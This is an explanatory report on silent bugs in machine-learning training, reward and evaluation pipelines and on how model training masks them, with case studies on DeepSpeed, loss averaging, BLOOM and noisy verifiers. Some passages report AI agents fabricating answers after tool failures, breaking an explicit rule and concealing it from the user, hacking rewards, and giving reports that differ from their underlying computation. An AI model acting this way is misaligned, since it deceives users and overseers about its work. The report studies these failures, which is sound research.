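# How capable AI models hide bugs in their own training, tool and evaluation pipelines

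## What it means for a model to hide a bug

A machine-learning pipeline is the software around a model, including the code that prepares the data, the training loop, the reward code that grades practice attempts, the tools the model can call, the evaluation harness that tests it and the serving software that delivers its answers to users. Like any software, it has bugs. Many of them crash the program, and an engineer reads the error message and fixes them. A silent bug raises no error, and the program keeps running but behaves incorrectly.

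Silent bugs are an old problem, but a capable model makes them harder to find. If a bug is upstream of the model, in a component that supplies its input, trains it or scores it, the model may learn to compensate for the bug or guess correctly despite it. The score engineers watch then stays about where they expected, so nobody inspects the code. This effect is called absorption, and it is what this report means when it says a model "hides" a bug. The word does not imply intent.

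### One pipeline, from raw data to published score

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a mathematics pipeline to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The pipeline starts with questions from a public collection, paired with worked solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1. A filter removes solutions that have wrong answers or are longer than 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), leaving about 46,000 pairs. Data code then has to turn each pair into tokens, insert the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and build a loss mask, which selects the tokens that count towards training.

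The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the example answers token by token. These examples contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, so the model learns to write one too.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own attempts and a verifier, code that marks each answer right or wrong, assigns the reward. This pipeline uses GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (the usual version then divides by the spread of the group's rewards). Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely.

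After 500 such steps, the evaluation harness runs the model on six mathematics benchmarks, caps the length of its answers, grades them and averages the results to produce the published score of 57.0. The grader is Math-Verify, the same program that filtered the data and verified answers during training. If Math-Verify failed to recognize some way of writing a fraction, all three stages would share the error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

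A model in daily use also needs serving software, which loads the finished weights and generates text for users, and tools such as databases, search or a command line, which let the model act as an agent.

Any of these parts can fail silently. Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper because bugs in shared training software, chiefly one in a library called DeepSpeed, had lowered the baseline results in several published papers. Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon checked five recently released models on up to three training frameworks each and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent (*Plumbline*, 2026). They point out that a falling loss (the error that training tries to reduce) shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, not that those tokens are the right ones.

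Inspecting the model itself more closely would not have caught most such faults. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models before training, examined 18 silent training errors from a public collection and found that the tool could not catch 15 of them. Those 15 were in the training loop, the data loader, the compiler or the code that distributes work across many chips. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with what Wen and colleagues found.

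### Why ordinary bugs surface

If a payroll program has the wrong tax rate, it prints the wrong tax, and someone eventually notices the error on a payslip. *Dynamic Impact Analysis*, a dissertation on software testing, gives three conditions for a test to detect a fault: the test has to execute the fault, the fault has to corrupt the program's state, and the corruption has to propagate to the output. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) estimates the probability of each step for each location in a program. The chance of detecting a fault is roughly the product of these probabilities, so a fault whose effects almost never reach the output is unlikely to be detected, however often the faulty line runs.

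*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. A line of code should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. With an input of 4, the faulty program computes 12 instead of 6. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the test fails. With an input of 5, it computes 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes even though the faulty line ran and produced a wrong value.

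Jahangirova and colleagues measured how often the effect of a real bug disappears before a check can detect it. Across 386 bugs, this essentially never happened when they checked results right at the faulty method. When they checked only the final output of a whole program (a JavaScript compiler, with 132 bugs), the rate was 11.4%. The further the check is from the fault, the more steps in between can erase the effect, and a benchmark score is about as far from a line of data code as a check can be.

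The toy program masks its bug by luck, but training tends to mask bugs because it changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the output error, whether that error came from the task or from a bug. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, gives an example. A layer of a neural network computes Wx + b from its input x, with weights W and biases b. A programmer writes the update for the biases as b ← b − α, where α is the learning rate, and forgets to multiply by the gradient. After t steps every bias has dropped by αt, so the biases have learned nothing from the data. But if the weights can shift by some ΔW such that ΔW·x is about αt for the inputs that actually occur, which is easy when one of the inputs is nearly constant, the layer's output stays about the same. The biases are still wrong, but the error doesn't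 show up in anything people look at.

A large language model can do something similar with no further training. When its prompt contains a garbled word, it will usually infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

### Four ways for the score to stay normal

1. Cancellation: the model compensates for the defect and its output is correct. Example: training code mirrors some of the pictures but forgets to swap "left" and "right" in their labels, and the network learns to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answer for them.
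2. Irrelevance: the metric never depended on the broken part. Example: the images in a visual quiz never load, and the questions turn out to be answerable from their text.
3. Invention: the model fills the gap with something made up. Example: a database query comes back cut short, and the agent reports a total anyway.
4. Silent workaround: the model notices the fault, gets round it and does not report it. Example: a tool returns something unexpected, the agent obtains the figure by a route its instructions forbid, and the user sees a clean answer.

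The example of the mirrored pictures comes from Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), which says that a network with such a bug will mostly train fine but "silently work a bit worse". The network usually uses some of its capacity to undo the programmer's mistake, and how much is unknown because nobody has run the correct version.

With irrelevance, unlike cancellation, the final state is wrong, but the test doesn't check the part that is wrong. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes a refinement of the three conditions that adds a fourth, "reveal", which requires the tester to observe an incorrect part of the final state. If the images are missing and the score doesn't depend on them, the score can't meet this condition.

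Invention is the worst of the four for the user, because the answer is false. It counts as absorption only if the monitored metric is something like "task completed" and nobody checks the answer against the truth. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) did check, and found that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent had accepted bad data when it first received it, without detecting a problem.

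In a silent workaround, the model detects the problem but doesn't report it. The post *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* describes an agent that met an unexpected tool response, broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user, though the post acknowledges that excerpts from a chain of thought are unreliable evidence on their own. A model that registers a failure may not say so. In the experiments of *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), the visible report could differ from the computation that supports a verdict of failure.

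### Where reward hacking begins

In reward hacking, a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw. If a verifier accepts any program that exits without an error, for example, a model in training may find that exiting immediately is the easiest way to pass. People easily confuse reward hacking with absorption, because both leave a bug in place behind a healthy-looking score. But reward hacking makes the score higher than the work deserves, while in absorption the model gains nothing from the bug and the score holds up despite it.

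In principle, researchers could test which happened by repairing the flaw, retraining the model and measuring its score again. The score should stay the same or rise a little if the model had absorbed the bug, and fall if it had been hacking the reward.

The test gives a less clear result for invention. An agent that makes up a total after a failed query is at first only filling a gap. But if the agent is trained with a grader that does not distinguish made-up totals from real ones, the invention earns reward and training produces more of it. The invention is then reward hacking by any reasonable definition, though the behaviour looks the same from outside. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that among many models, those that cheat more on agentic tasks also invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that does not exist.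 The post calls this weak evidence of a shared tendency and allows that the common cause could be something as ordinary as the developer's priorities.

### The Keras study

Systematic work on silent bugs in machine-learning software began before language models dominated the field. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) studied TensorFlow, a widely used library for building neural networks, through its high-level interface Keras. Three reviewers independently read 1,168 closed bug reports and kept the 77 in which the bug was real, reproducible, silent and eventually fixed. They then sorted these by the bug's effect on the user's program.

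| Effect on the user's program | Share of the 77 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | The reported average loss ignores that the last batch is smaller |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | The user sets the learning rate to zero and the weights keep moving |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar floods the screen |
| Wrong save or reload | 13% | Accuracy drops from 100% to 50% after saving and reloading |
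| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | A custom layer reports the wrong output shape |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation runs 25 times slower than in the previous major version |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | The library builds a duplicate layer that wastes memory |

They also graded each bug by whether it affected only the user interface (the lowest of four levels), the information shown about the model, the model's operation or its results (the highest). The flooded screen is at the lowest level. At the highest, 13 bugs were wrong calculations, the largest group, and another six were wrong saves or reloads.

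Of the 103 developers who answered a follow-up survey, 72.8% considered silent bugs more troublesome than bugs that cause crashes. One said of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway", which describes absorption from the developer's side. All 77 bugs are in the sample because somebody noticed and reported them, so the sample excludes any bug that a model absorbed completely. The shares in the table therefore describe reported silent bugs and are a poor guide to unnoticed ones.

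More recent work actively searches for silent bugs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used language models to turn old bug reports into new test programs for similar functions, and found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, another leading library. Of these, 74% had been there for more than three years. They argue that silent bugs are hard to find because there is no general oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right. By their count, eight of nine types of silent bug have no oracle that covers the whole type. *Ekka* (2026) looked beyond training libraries and gathered 90 silent errors from two popular programs for serving language models.

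### A virtue, or lost evidence

One view is that fault tolerance is good and engineers should want more of it. Hardware sometimes silently computes a wrong number, and Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that such corruption can behave like benign numerical noise. A training run that stopped for every harmless error would waste a lot of expensive machine time. The case is at least as strong for agents, whose tools routinely time out and return errors. Despite its alarming numbers, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* starts from the premise that an agent that cannot recover from such failures is not fit for production. Some researchers measure tolerance. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces a tool that injects faults at any chosen point of a model's computation to study how well the model withstands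 them.

The opposing view is that a system's tolerance of bugs destroys the evidence that it was built as intended. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, argue that a model's accuracy cannot show that the program that trained it is correct, because nobody knows what accuracy a correct program would have reached. If a network gets 5% of its test cases wrong, that might be the best possible result, or a correct program might have achieved 3%. On this view, lost accuracy is only part of the problem with an absorbed bug. The compensation was fitted to the training conditions and may fail when they change. Jahangirova and colleagues have the same worry about conventional software, and liken unpropagated faults to unexploded mines.

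The two attitudes are partly compatible, because a system can tolerate a fault and also log it. The second rules out only tolerating faults without recording them. For corruption that does real harm (loss spikes, or weights that drift and stay wrong), Altenbernd and colleagues recommend recomputing the latest training step, which takes little compute. But this works only if something detects the corruption first.

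## Bugs in data preparation and training code

A network that trains from scratch can undo some preprocessing errors exactly, and a few lines of algebra show which ones. Suppose the first layer should receive an input x (the pixel values of a picture, say) and compute Wx + c from it, with weights W and biases c. A bug in the data code delivers x′ = Ax + b instead, where the matrix A mixes or rescales the numbers and b shifts them. If A has an inverse, a layer with weights WA⁻¹ and biases c − WA⁻¹b computes, on the faulty input,

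WA⁻¹(Ax + b) + c − WA⁻¹b = Wx + c.

That is what the original layer computes on clean input. Every later layer therefore receives the same numbers, and the predictions, loss and accuracy don't change.

Swapped colour channels are one example. Some image software stores a pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and some in the order blue, green, red. If a programmer mixes them up, A is the matrix that exchanges the first and third numbers, and b is zero. Exchanging them twice restores the original, so A⁻¹ = A, and the compensating layer is the original layer with its red and blue weights exchanged. This layer is no harder to learn than the original. The starting weights are random and follow the same distribution for every channel, so a network that trains on swapped pictures is statistically identical to one that trains on correct pictures. No benchmark score can reveal the bug as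 long as the test pictures go through the same faulty code.

Even if a compensating layer exists, training may not reach it, so the bugs that survive are the ones training can easily compensate for. For example, pixel values run from 0 to 255, and data code usually divides them by 255. If that step is missing, weights 255 times smaller would give the same output. But the gradient is now 255 times larger, and so is the input that the changed weights multiply, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the layer's output about 65,000 times as much as intended. The loss will probably explode, and somebody will look at the code.

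### Where the compensation breaks down

If the data code turns colour pictures grey, each pixel's three numbers become one, so A has no inverse. The network may still do well at telling cats from dogs, but no weights will let it recover the colour of a traffic light. *torchtest2* lists a worse silent bug, in which the code shuffles the inputs and labels independently, so each picture is paired with some other picture's label. The network can then learn nothing that helps it label new pictures except how common each label is. If 95% of the labels are the same, it will still score 95% by always predicting that label.

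Another bug, long common in PyTorch programs, reduced the variety of the training data without changing the labels. Image models usually train on randomly altered copies of each picture, such as cropped or mirrored ones, a technique called augmentation. PyTorch can prepare pictures in several worker processes at once. Many programmers drew the random numbers for these alterations from NumPy, a separate numerical library. A worker that starts as a copy of the main process also copies the state of NumPy's random number generator, so all the workers draw the same numbers. With four workers, a pass over the data contains about a quarter as many different random draws as the programmer intended.

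*Python seeds for random number generators with multiprocessing* explained the cause of the bug in July 2019, and a user who had run into it started the thread *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations* on PyTorch's forum. The bug was still widespread in April 2021. By then Tanel Pärnamaa had gone through thousands of public code repositories and reported that the vast majority had it, according to *the quest for prng*, a blog post that considers the behaviour a feature. The bug didn't show up in the loss, because each altered picture was a valid training example. How much the repeated augmentations reduce accuracy depends on how much the model needed the variety. PyTorch's documentation now includes a short function that gives each worker its own NumPy seed.

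The algebra also assumes that the weights are trainable and start untrained. Most training of language models starts from pretrained weights, which already encode a particular input format. A tokenizer that numbered its tokens in a scrambled but consistent order would make no difference to a model trained from scratch, but it would make a pretrained model produce nonsense. Further training can repair some of this damage, which makes the bug easy to miss. When Wen and colleagues loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b into one training framework, the loading code transposed (swapped the rows and columns of) a weight matrix in all 32 "experts", the parallel sub-networks between which the model routes its tokens. The matrices are square, so a shape check could not detect the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed its convergence checks,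 which tested whether training was stable but not whether the loss was at the right level. The starting loss was worse than chance, since assigning equal probability to each of the model's roughly 200,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.2. Anyone who knew roughly where the loss should start would have caught the bug at the first step.

Errors in conversation formatting are subtler. Wen and colleagues found 12 problems in which the framework's tokens or loss mask differed from those of the official release, and 11 were silent. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The loss fell as usual because that token didn't count towards it.

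Such formatting faults can matter far more than numerical ones. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers using two independently written training programs. Comparing the programs exposed 17 faults that work on a single program had missed. The worst, a mismatch in how the programs rendered the clinical text, changed the loss on held-out data by 0.15, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. The study covers only one small model and one dataset, but it shows how an engineer who checks only the numerical code could easily miss the biggest error.

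Finally, the bug may be present in training but not in deployment. The compensated layer then receives clean input x and computes WA⁻¹x + c − WA⁻¹b, so the compensation introduces an error of W(A⁻¹ − I)x − WA⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. In the colour example, the network would treat red fire engines as blue in a phone app with correct image code. The same thing happens if somebody fixes the data code without retraining the network. The score drops right after the fix, which makes the fix look wrong.

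### The DeepSpeed optimizer bug

A bug in the training loop can do damage even when the data are perfect. The best-documented recent case, which Limozin and colleagues published in April 2026, was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs.

Large batches of examples often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so training code splits a batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients up before it changes the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example with 4 micro-batches of 8 examples, which together act as a batch of 32. DeepSpeed can save more GPU memory by offloading the optimizer, the code that turns gradients into weight changes, to the CPU and the computer's main memory. The gradients are still on the GPU, so the program has to copy them to main memory before each update.

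The command that copied the gradients to the CPU was in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the later gradients correctly, but the code never copied the total to the CPU, so the optimizer updated the weights from the first micro-batch alone. In Hugging Face's example, 24 of the 32 examples would have had no effect on the update, although the GPU had processed them.

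A change to DeepSpeed introduced the bug in September 2024, and it lasted about a year and a half. It also affected software built on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular packages for fine-tuning language models. Limozin and colleagues submitted a repair that moves the copying command out of the branch, and DeepSpeed's developers merged it. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the note that accompanies the repair, acknowledges that a comment on the original change had already pointed out the problem.

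The following explanation of why the loss kept falling is inferred from how the optimizer works, and Limozin and colleagues did not test it. If examples are assigned to micro-batches at random, the gradient of the first micro-batch points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of the whole batch, though it is noisier. It is also too small, because training code normally divides each of the k micro-batch gradients by k so that their sum is an average. With only one left, the total is about 1/k of what it should be.

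The usual optimizer for language models, Adam, largely cancels that factor. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by about

η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of four, m and √v both shrink by a factor of four, and the ratio hardly changes.

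The extra noise slows learning. Let G be the average gradient for some weight and σ the typical noise in one micro-batch. Averaging k micro-batches cuts the noise to σ/√k, so a correct run moves in the right direction at a rate of about G/√(G² + σ²/k), compared with G/√(G² + σ²) for the faulty run. When noise dominates, as it often does in fine-tuning with small batches, the correct run makes about √k times as much progress per step. With four micro-batches, the faulty run would learn at roughly half speed. Its loss curve would have a normal shape, but the model would have learned less than it should have.

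Adam largely cancels errors in gradient scale, which probably hides other bugs too. Wen and colleagues found that some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient when the software split the model across eight GPUs, and the loss still fell. The cancellation weakens when gradients are not much larger than ε. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes a fault that divided gradients by 65,536. If a typical gradient is 0.00001 and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, dividing by four barely affects the weight change, but dividing by 65,536 leaves the gradient far below ε and cuts the weight change to about 1.5% of its proper size. The model then barely learns, which makes the bug much easier to notice.

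Limozin and colleagues found that the run with the accumulation bug had a higher average loss and a much lower gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) than a correct run. Both differences are obvious when the two runs are plotted together, but a team with only the faulty run's curves would have no particular reason to think anything was wrong.

### A mean of means

The other bug in the same study averages the loss incorrectly. Say one mini-batch contains 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another contains 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The true average over all 1,000 tokens is (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0)/1,000 = 1.1. The faulty code takes the average of the two mini-batch averages, which gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5.

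The effect on training is worse than the misreported number. Training follows the gradient of this average, so each token in the short mini-batch has nine times the influence of a token in the long one. The same thing happens when several GPUs each average their own share of the tokens and the software averages the results. Limozin and colleagues trace the mistake to pretraining code, where it does no harm because the software packs text so that every GPU gets the same number of tokens, and a mean of equal-sized means is the true mean. In fine-tuning, answers differ in length, so the error affects almost every step.

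According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the makers of the fine-tuning package Unsloth, someone it calls only Zhaofeng discovered this bug in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Both noticed that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch at once, though the two should be mathematically equivalent. The gap remained when researchers accumulated the gradients at higher precision, which should have ruled out a popular explanation, rounding error.

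Unsloth's developers, Daniel and Michael Han, kept the total batch size at 16 and varied the number of gradient accumulation steps. The reported loss rose with the number of steps. When they removed the division by token count, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in the denominator. They also compared the final weights with those from full-batch training. The distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps rose, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone, so the bug changed the model as well as the reported loss. Within days they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix to its widely used training code.

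Their post includes a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof relies on the assumption that every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If we swap the two losses in the example above, so that the 900 tokens have a loss of 2.0 and the 100 tokens a loss of 1.0, the true mean is 1.9 but the faulty code still reports 1.5. The faulty loss can therefore be too high or too low, so an engineer can't reliably find the bug by looking for only one of these.

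Hugging Face's fix did not reach every project with the same few lines of code. Another training framework, verl, fixed its version in November 2025. Limozin and colleagues found the bug still present in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory in 2026, about five years after it was first discovered.

### What the repairs recovered

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of both bugs by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT in OpenRLHF with neither bug fixed, with one fixed and with both fixed. They also trained it in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and one general knowledge benchmark, with the spread over three runs. AIME 2024 has hard competition problems, and MATH-500 has easier ones.

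| Software | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs present | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 25.8 | 85.9 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 35.1 | 88.6 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 | 34.9 | 89.7 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 | 33.6 | 90.0 |

The optimizer bug accounts for most of the 5.7 points. The evidence that the averaging bug lowered the score is weaker, because fixing it alone gained 0.8 points, which is no more than the spread between runs. That fix did make the loss curve visibly less erratic.

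An average score of 48.3 doesn't obviously point to a bug. On MATH-500, which the base model was already well prepared for, the two bugs together lowered the score by less than four points, and readers routinely attribute differences of that size to settings. In this case, settings could have lowered the average just as much. One of the papers that Limozin and colleagues examined had used a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large for its SFT baseline. When they reproduced that baseline in bug-free software, it also averaged 48.3, so nobody could have told a broken optimizer from a poorly chosen learning rate by the score alone.

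The optimizer bug led to wrong conclusions about training methods. Several groups had proposed "mixed-policy" training, which blends supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions with reinforcement learning (RL), and had reported that it beat the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL. But the new methods ran in verl, which did not have the bug, while the SFT baselines for at least some of them ran in the affected software, so the bug lowered only the baseline scores. The Prefix-RFT paper reused baselines from the earlier LUFFY paper, so the same deflated figures supported both papers' claims.

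With correct software, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on the six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY scored 46.3 and ReLIFT 48.8 when Limozin and colleagues reran them, somewhat below the results in the original papers (50.1 for LUFFY). The reported score for Prefix-RFT was 51.8. HPT, at 52.7, and SRFT, at 53.2, were slightly ahead of SFT alone, but the standard sequence of SFT and then RL beat all five methods with 57.0. It still scored 55.6 when the RL stage was cut from 500 steps to 50, which took a little over half of LUFFY's computation. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5, ahead of SFT and then RL at 59.9.

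The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that had seen far less mathematics in pretraining. SFT alone averaged 33.9 and the full sequence 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method. Part of that gap comes from skipping the imitation stage, without which Llama collects almost no reward early on. The repair experiment in the table covers only Qwen, so it is unknown how much the bugs lowered Llama's baseline.

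The earlier papers had given Llama a simplified prompt, on the grounds that it couldn't follow the full one. After correct SFT, it followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues cautiously suggest that the earlier failure was a symptom of poor training. If they are right, researchers had mistaken an effect of the bug for a limitation of Llama, the weaker model. Qwen, which had extensive mathematical pretraining, had shown no such symptom.

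Limozin and colleagues note that they tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained them only on mathematics, and reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each. The ReLIFT paper did not release its exact SFT configuration and the HPT paper did not describe its own, so Limozin and colleagues are assuming that the bugs affected both. Although the published comparisons are invalid, mixed-policy training might still help if it started from a model with proper SFT, which none of the papers had tried.

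### Lost updates and drifting copies

Faults of this kind occur in many parts of training software. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes and traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the framework, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware and 8% to compilers. Most of the errors produced a model that was wrong or worse than it should have been.

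Some bugs come from attempts to save memory. Wen and colleagues describe a run that stored its weights only in bf16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but poor precision. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adam typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000005, so a weight of 0.02 rounds back to 0.02 after the update. Only weights very close to zero, where bf16 numbers are closer together, can change. The standard fix is to keep a second copy of the weights at 32-bit precision and update that copy.

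Restarting is another weak point, because long runs stop and resume many times and the software has to restore each part of the training state separately. In one case in Wen and colleagues' study, the optimizer lost its count of completed steps, which Adam uses to correct its running averages. The loss after resuming differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, far more than the 0.02% at most between repeated uninterrupted runs. People resuming a real job have no uninterrupted run to compare with. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems in the study were in runs that passed their convergence checks.

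The best-known older case is BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that it trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022, with a new optimizer written for the bf16 format. A model that large doesn't fit on one GPU, so the software split each big layer across several. It didn't split the layer norms, which are small layers that standardise the numbers passing through the network, then multiply each by a learned factor and add a learned offset. Each GPU in a group held its own copy of these layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical.

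The GPUs' copies of the layer norms drifted apart because of a bug in gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients that are too large. The optimizer clipped the layer norms' gradients only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates. Loss and accuracy showed nothing abnormal. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why the loss held up, but a likely reason is that the next layer could compensate, as with the colour channels. A layer norm's factor and offset also have the form Ax + b, and each GPU's slice of the next layer trained together with that GPU's own copy, so it could adjust to that copy's values.

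The adjustment works only while the copies stay separate. To serve the model, or to resume training on a different arrangement of GPUs, engineers have to merge the slices into one file with a single copy of each layer norm, so most slices get a layer norm they were not trained with. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced this in a small model, merging raised test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000, while the training metrics stayed normal.

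BLOOM's developers found the divergence by luck after 10 days, while investigating a different error. Ten days on 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours, nearly a tenth of the whole run, though the team was able to merge the weights and continue. Accounts differ on how long the repair took, even from the same researchers. The paper gives 9 further days in one place and 12 in another, while conference slides by Jiang and colleagues say 4. Hugging Face's article, published after training had finished, cites the loss curve as evidence of a "relatively smooth process".

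The workaround nearly introduced another silent error. In March 2022 the GitHub user thomasw21 proposed a "hack" that averaged the layer norms across GPUs every time the model processed a batch (thomasw21 (2022), *Sync layer norm*). A test that resumed training from a saved checkpoint crashed. The developer then explained that each pass overwrote the stored weights with their sum across the GPUs, when it should only have read them. The corrected version copies the weights first.

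## Reward code that marks answers wrongly

A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. A verifier that compares answers as text will reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. A program that crashes on an empty list will pass unit tests that don't include one. Neither mistake raises an error, and the average reward, which engineers watch during training, can look normal despite both.

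The true-positive rate (TPR) of a verifier is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a model gets a share a of its attempts right, and each accepted attempt earns a reward of 1. The right attempts then add TPR × a to the average reward, and the wrong ones add FPR × (1 − a). The total is

observed reward = FPR + J × a, where J = TPR − FPR.

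A verifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.5. If the model's accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the observed reward rises from 0.45 to 0.65. A perfect verifier would produce the same curve for a model whose accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.65, so the curve doesn't reveal the fault. The reward can't go above 0.7, but that just makes it look as if some of the problems are too hard. When accuracy is below 0.4, the same verifier overstates it, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones it rejects.

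### What GRPO's normalisation removes

Some reward bugs don't affect training at all. GRPO's score for an attempt with reward r, called its advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny constant, as in Adam. Suppose a bug replaces every r with αr + β, where α is positive. The mean becomes α × mean + β and the standard deviation grows by the factor α, so both α and β cancel.

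In the earlier example of two right attempts out of eight, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. If the reward code pays 3.1 and 3.0 instead of 1 and 0, the advantages are the same. The logged reward looks strange, but training produces the same model as it would with correct code. This holds even if α and β differ from problem to problem, because GRPO normalises each group separately.

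Normalisation cancels a scaling bug only if the bug rescales the whole reward. Many pipelines reward right answers and add a small bonus for correct formatting. If a bug divides only the reward for right answers by 100, the formatting bonus dominates, and normalisation can't restore the balance.

A negative α is much worse. The standard deviation is always positive, so it doesn't cancel the minus sign, and every advantage changes sign. Training then makes right answers rarer, while the reward that the faulty code reports goes up.

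*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a bug of this kind. While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This usually produces incoherent text, which is easy to notice, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to natural language. The resulting model wrote fluent text while optimising for negative sentiment.

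### The sign of J

A verifier that makes random mistakes falls between these two cases. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its effect on GRPO. On average, a right answer earns J more than a wrong one, and after normalisation the gap is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that the model gets a particular problem wrong, and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model

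dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, p only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

The equation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of each other and depend only on whether an answer is right. It also assumes small training steps, no KL penalty, and a model that sometimes solves the problem. If the model never solves it, p stays at 1 because there is no right answer to reinforce.

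To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs per setting.

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
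| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The last row is the most alarming. The formula puts the average observed reward at about 0.587 when 12.8% of answers are right and at 0.600 when almost none are. An engineer would see a nearly flat line that rises slightly, and might well decide to train for longer, while the model was losing almost all its ability to solve these problems.

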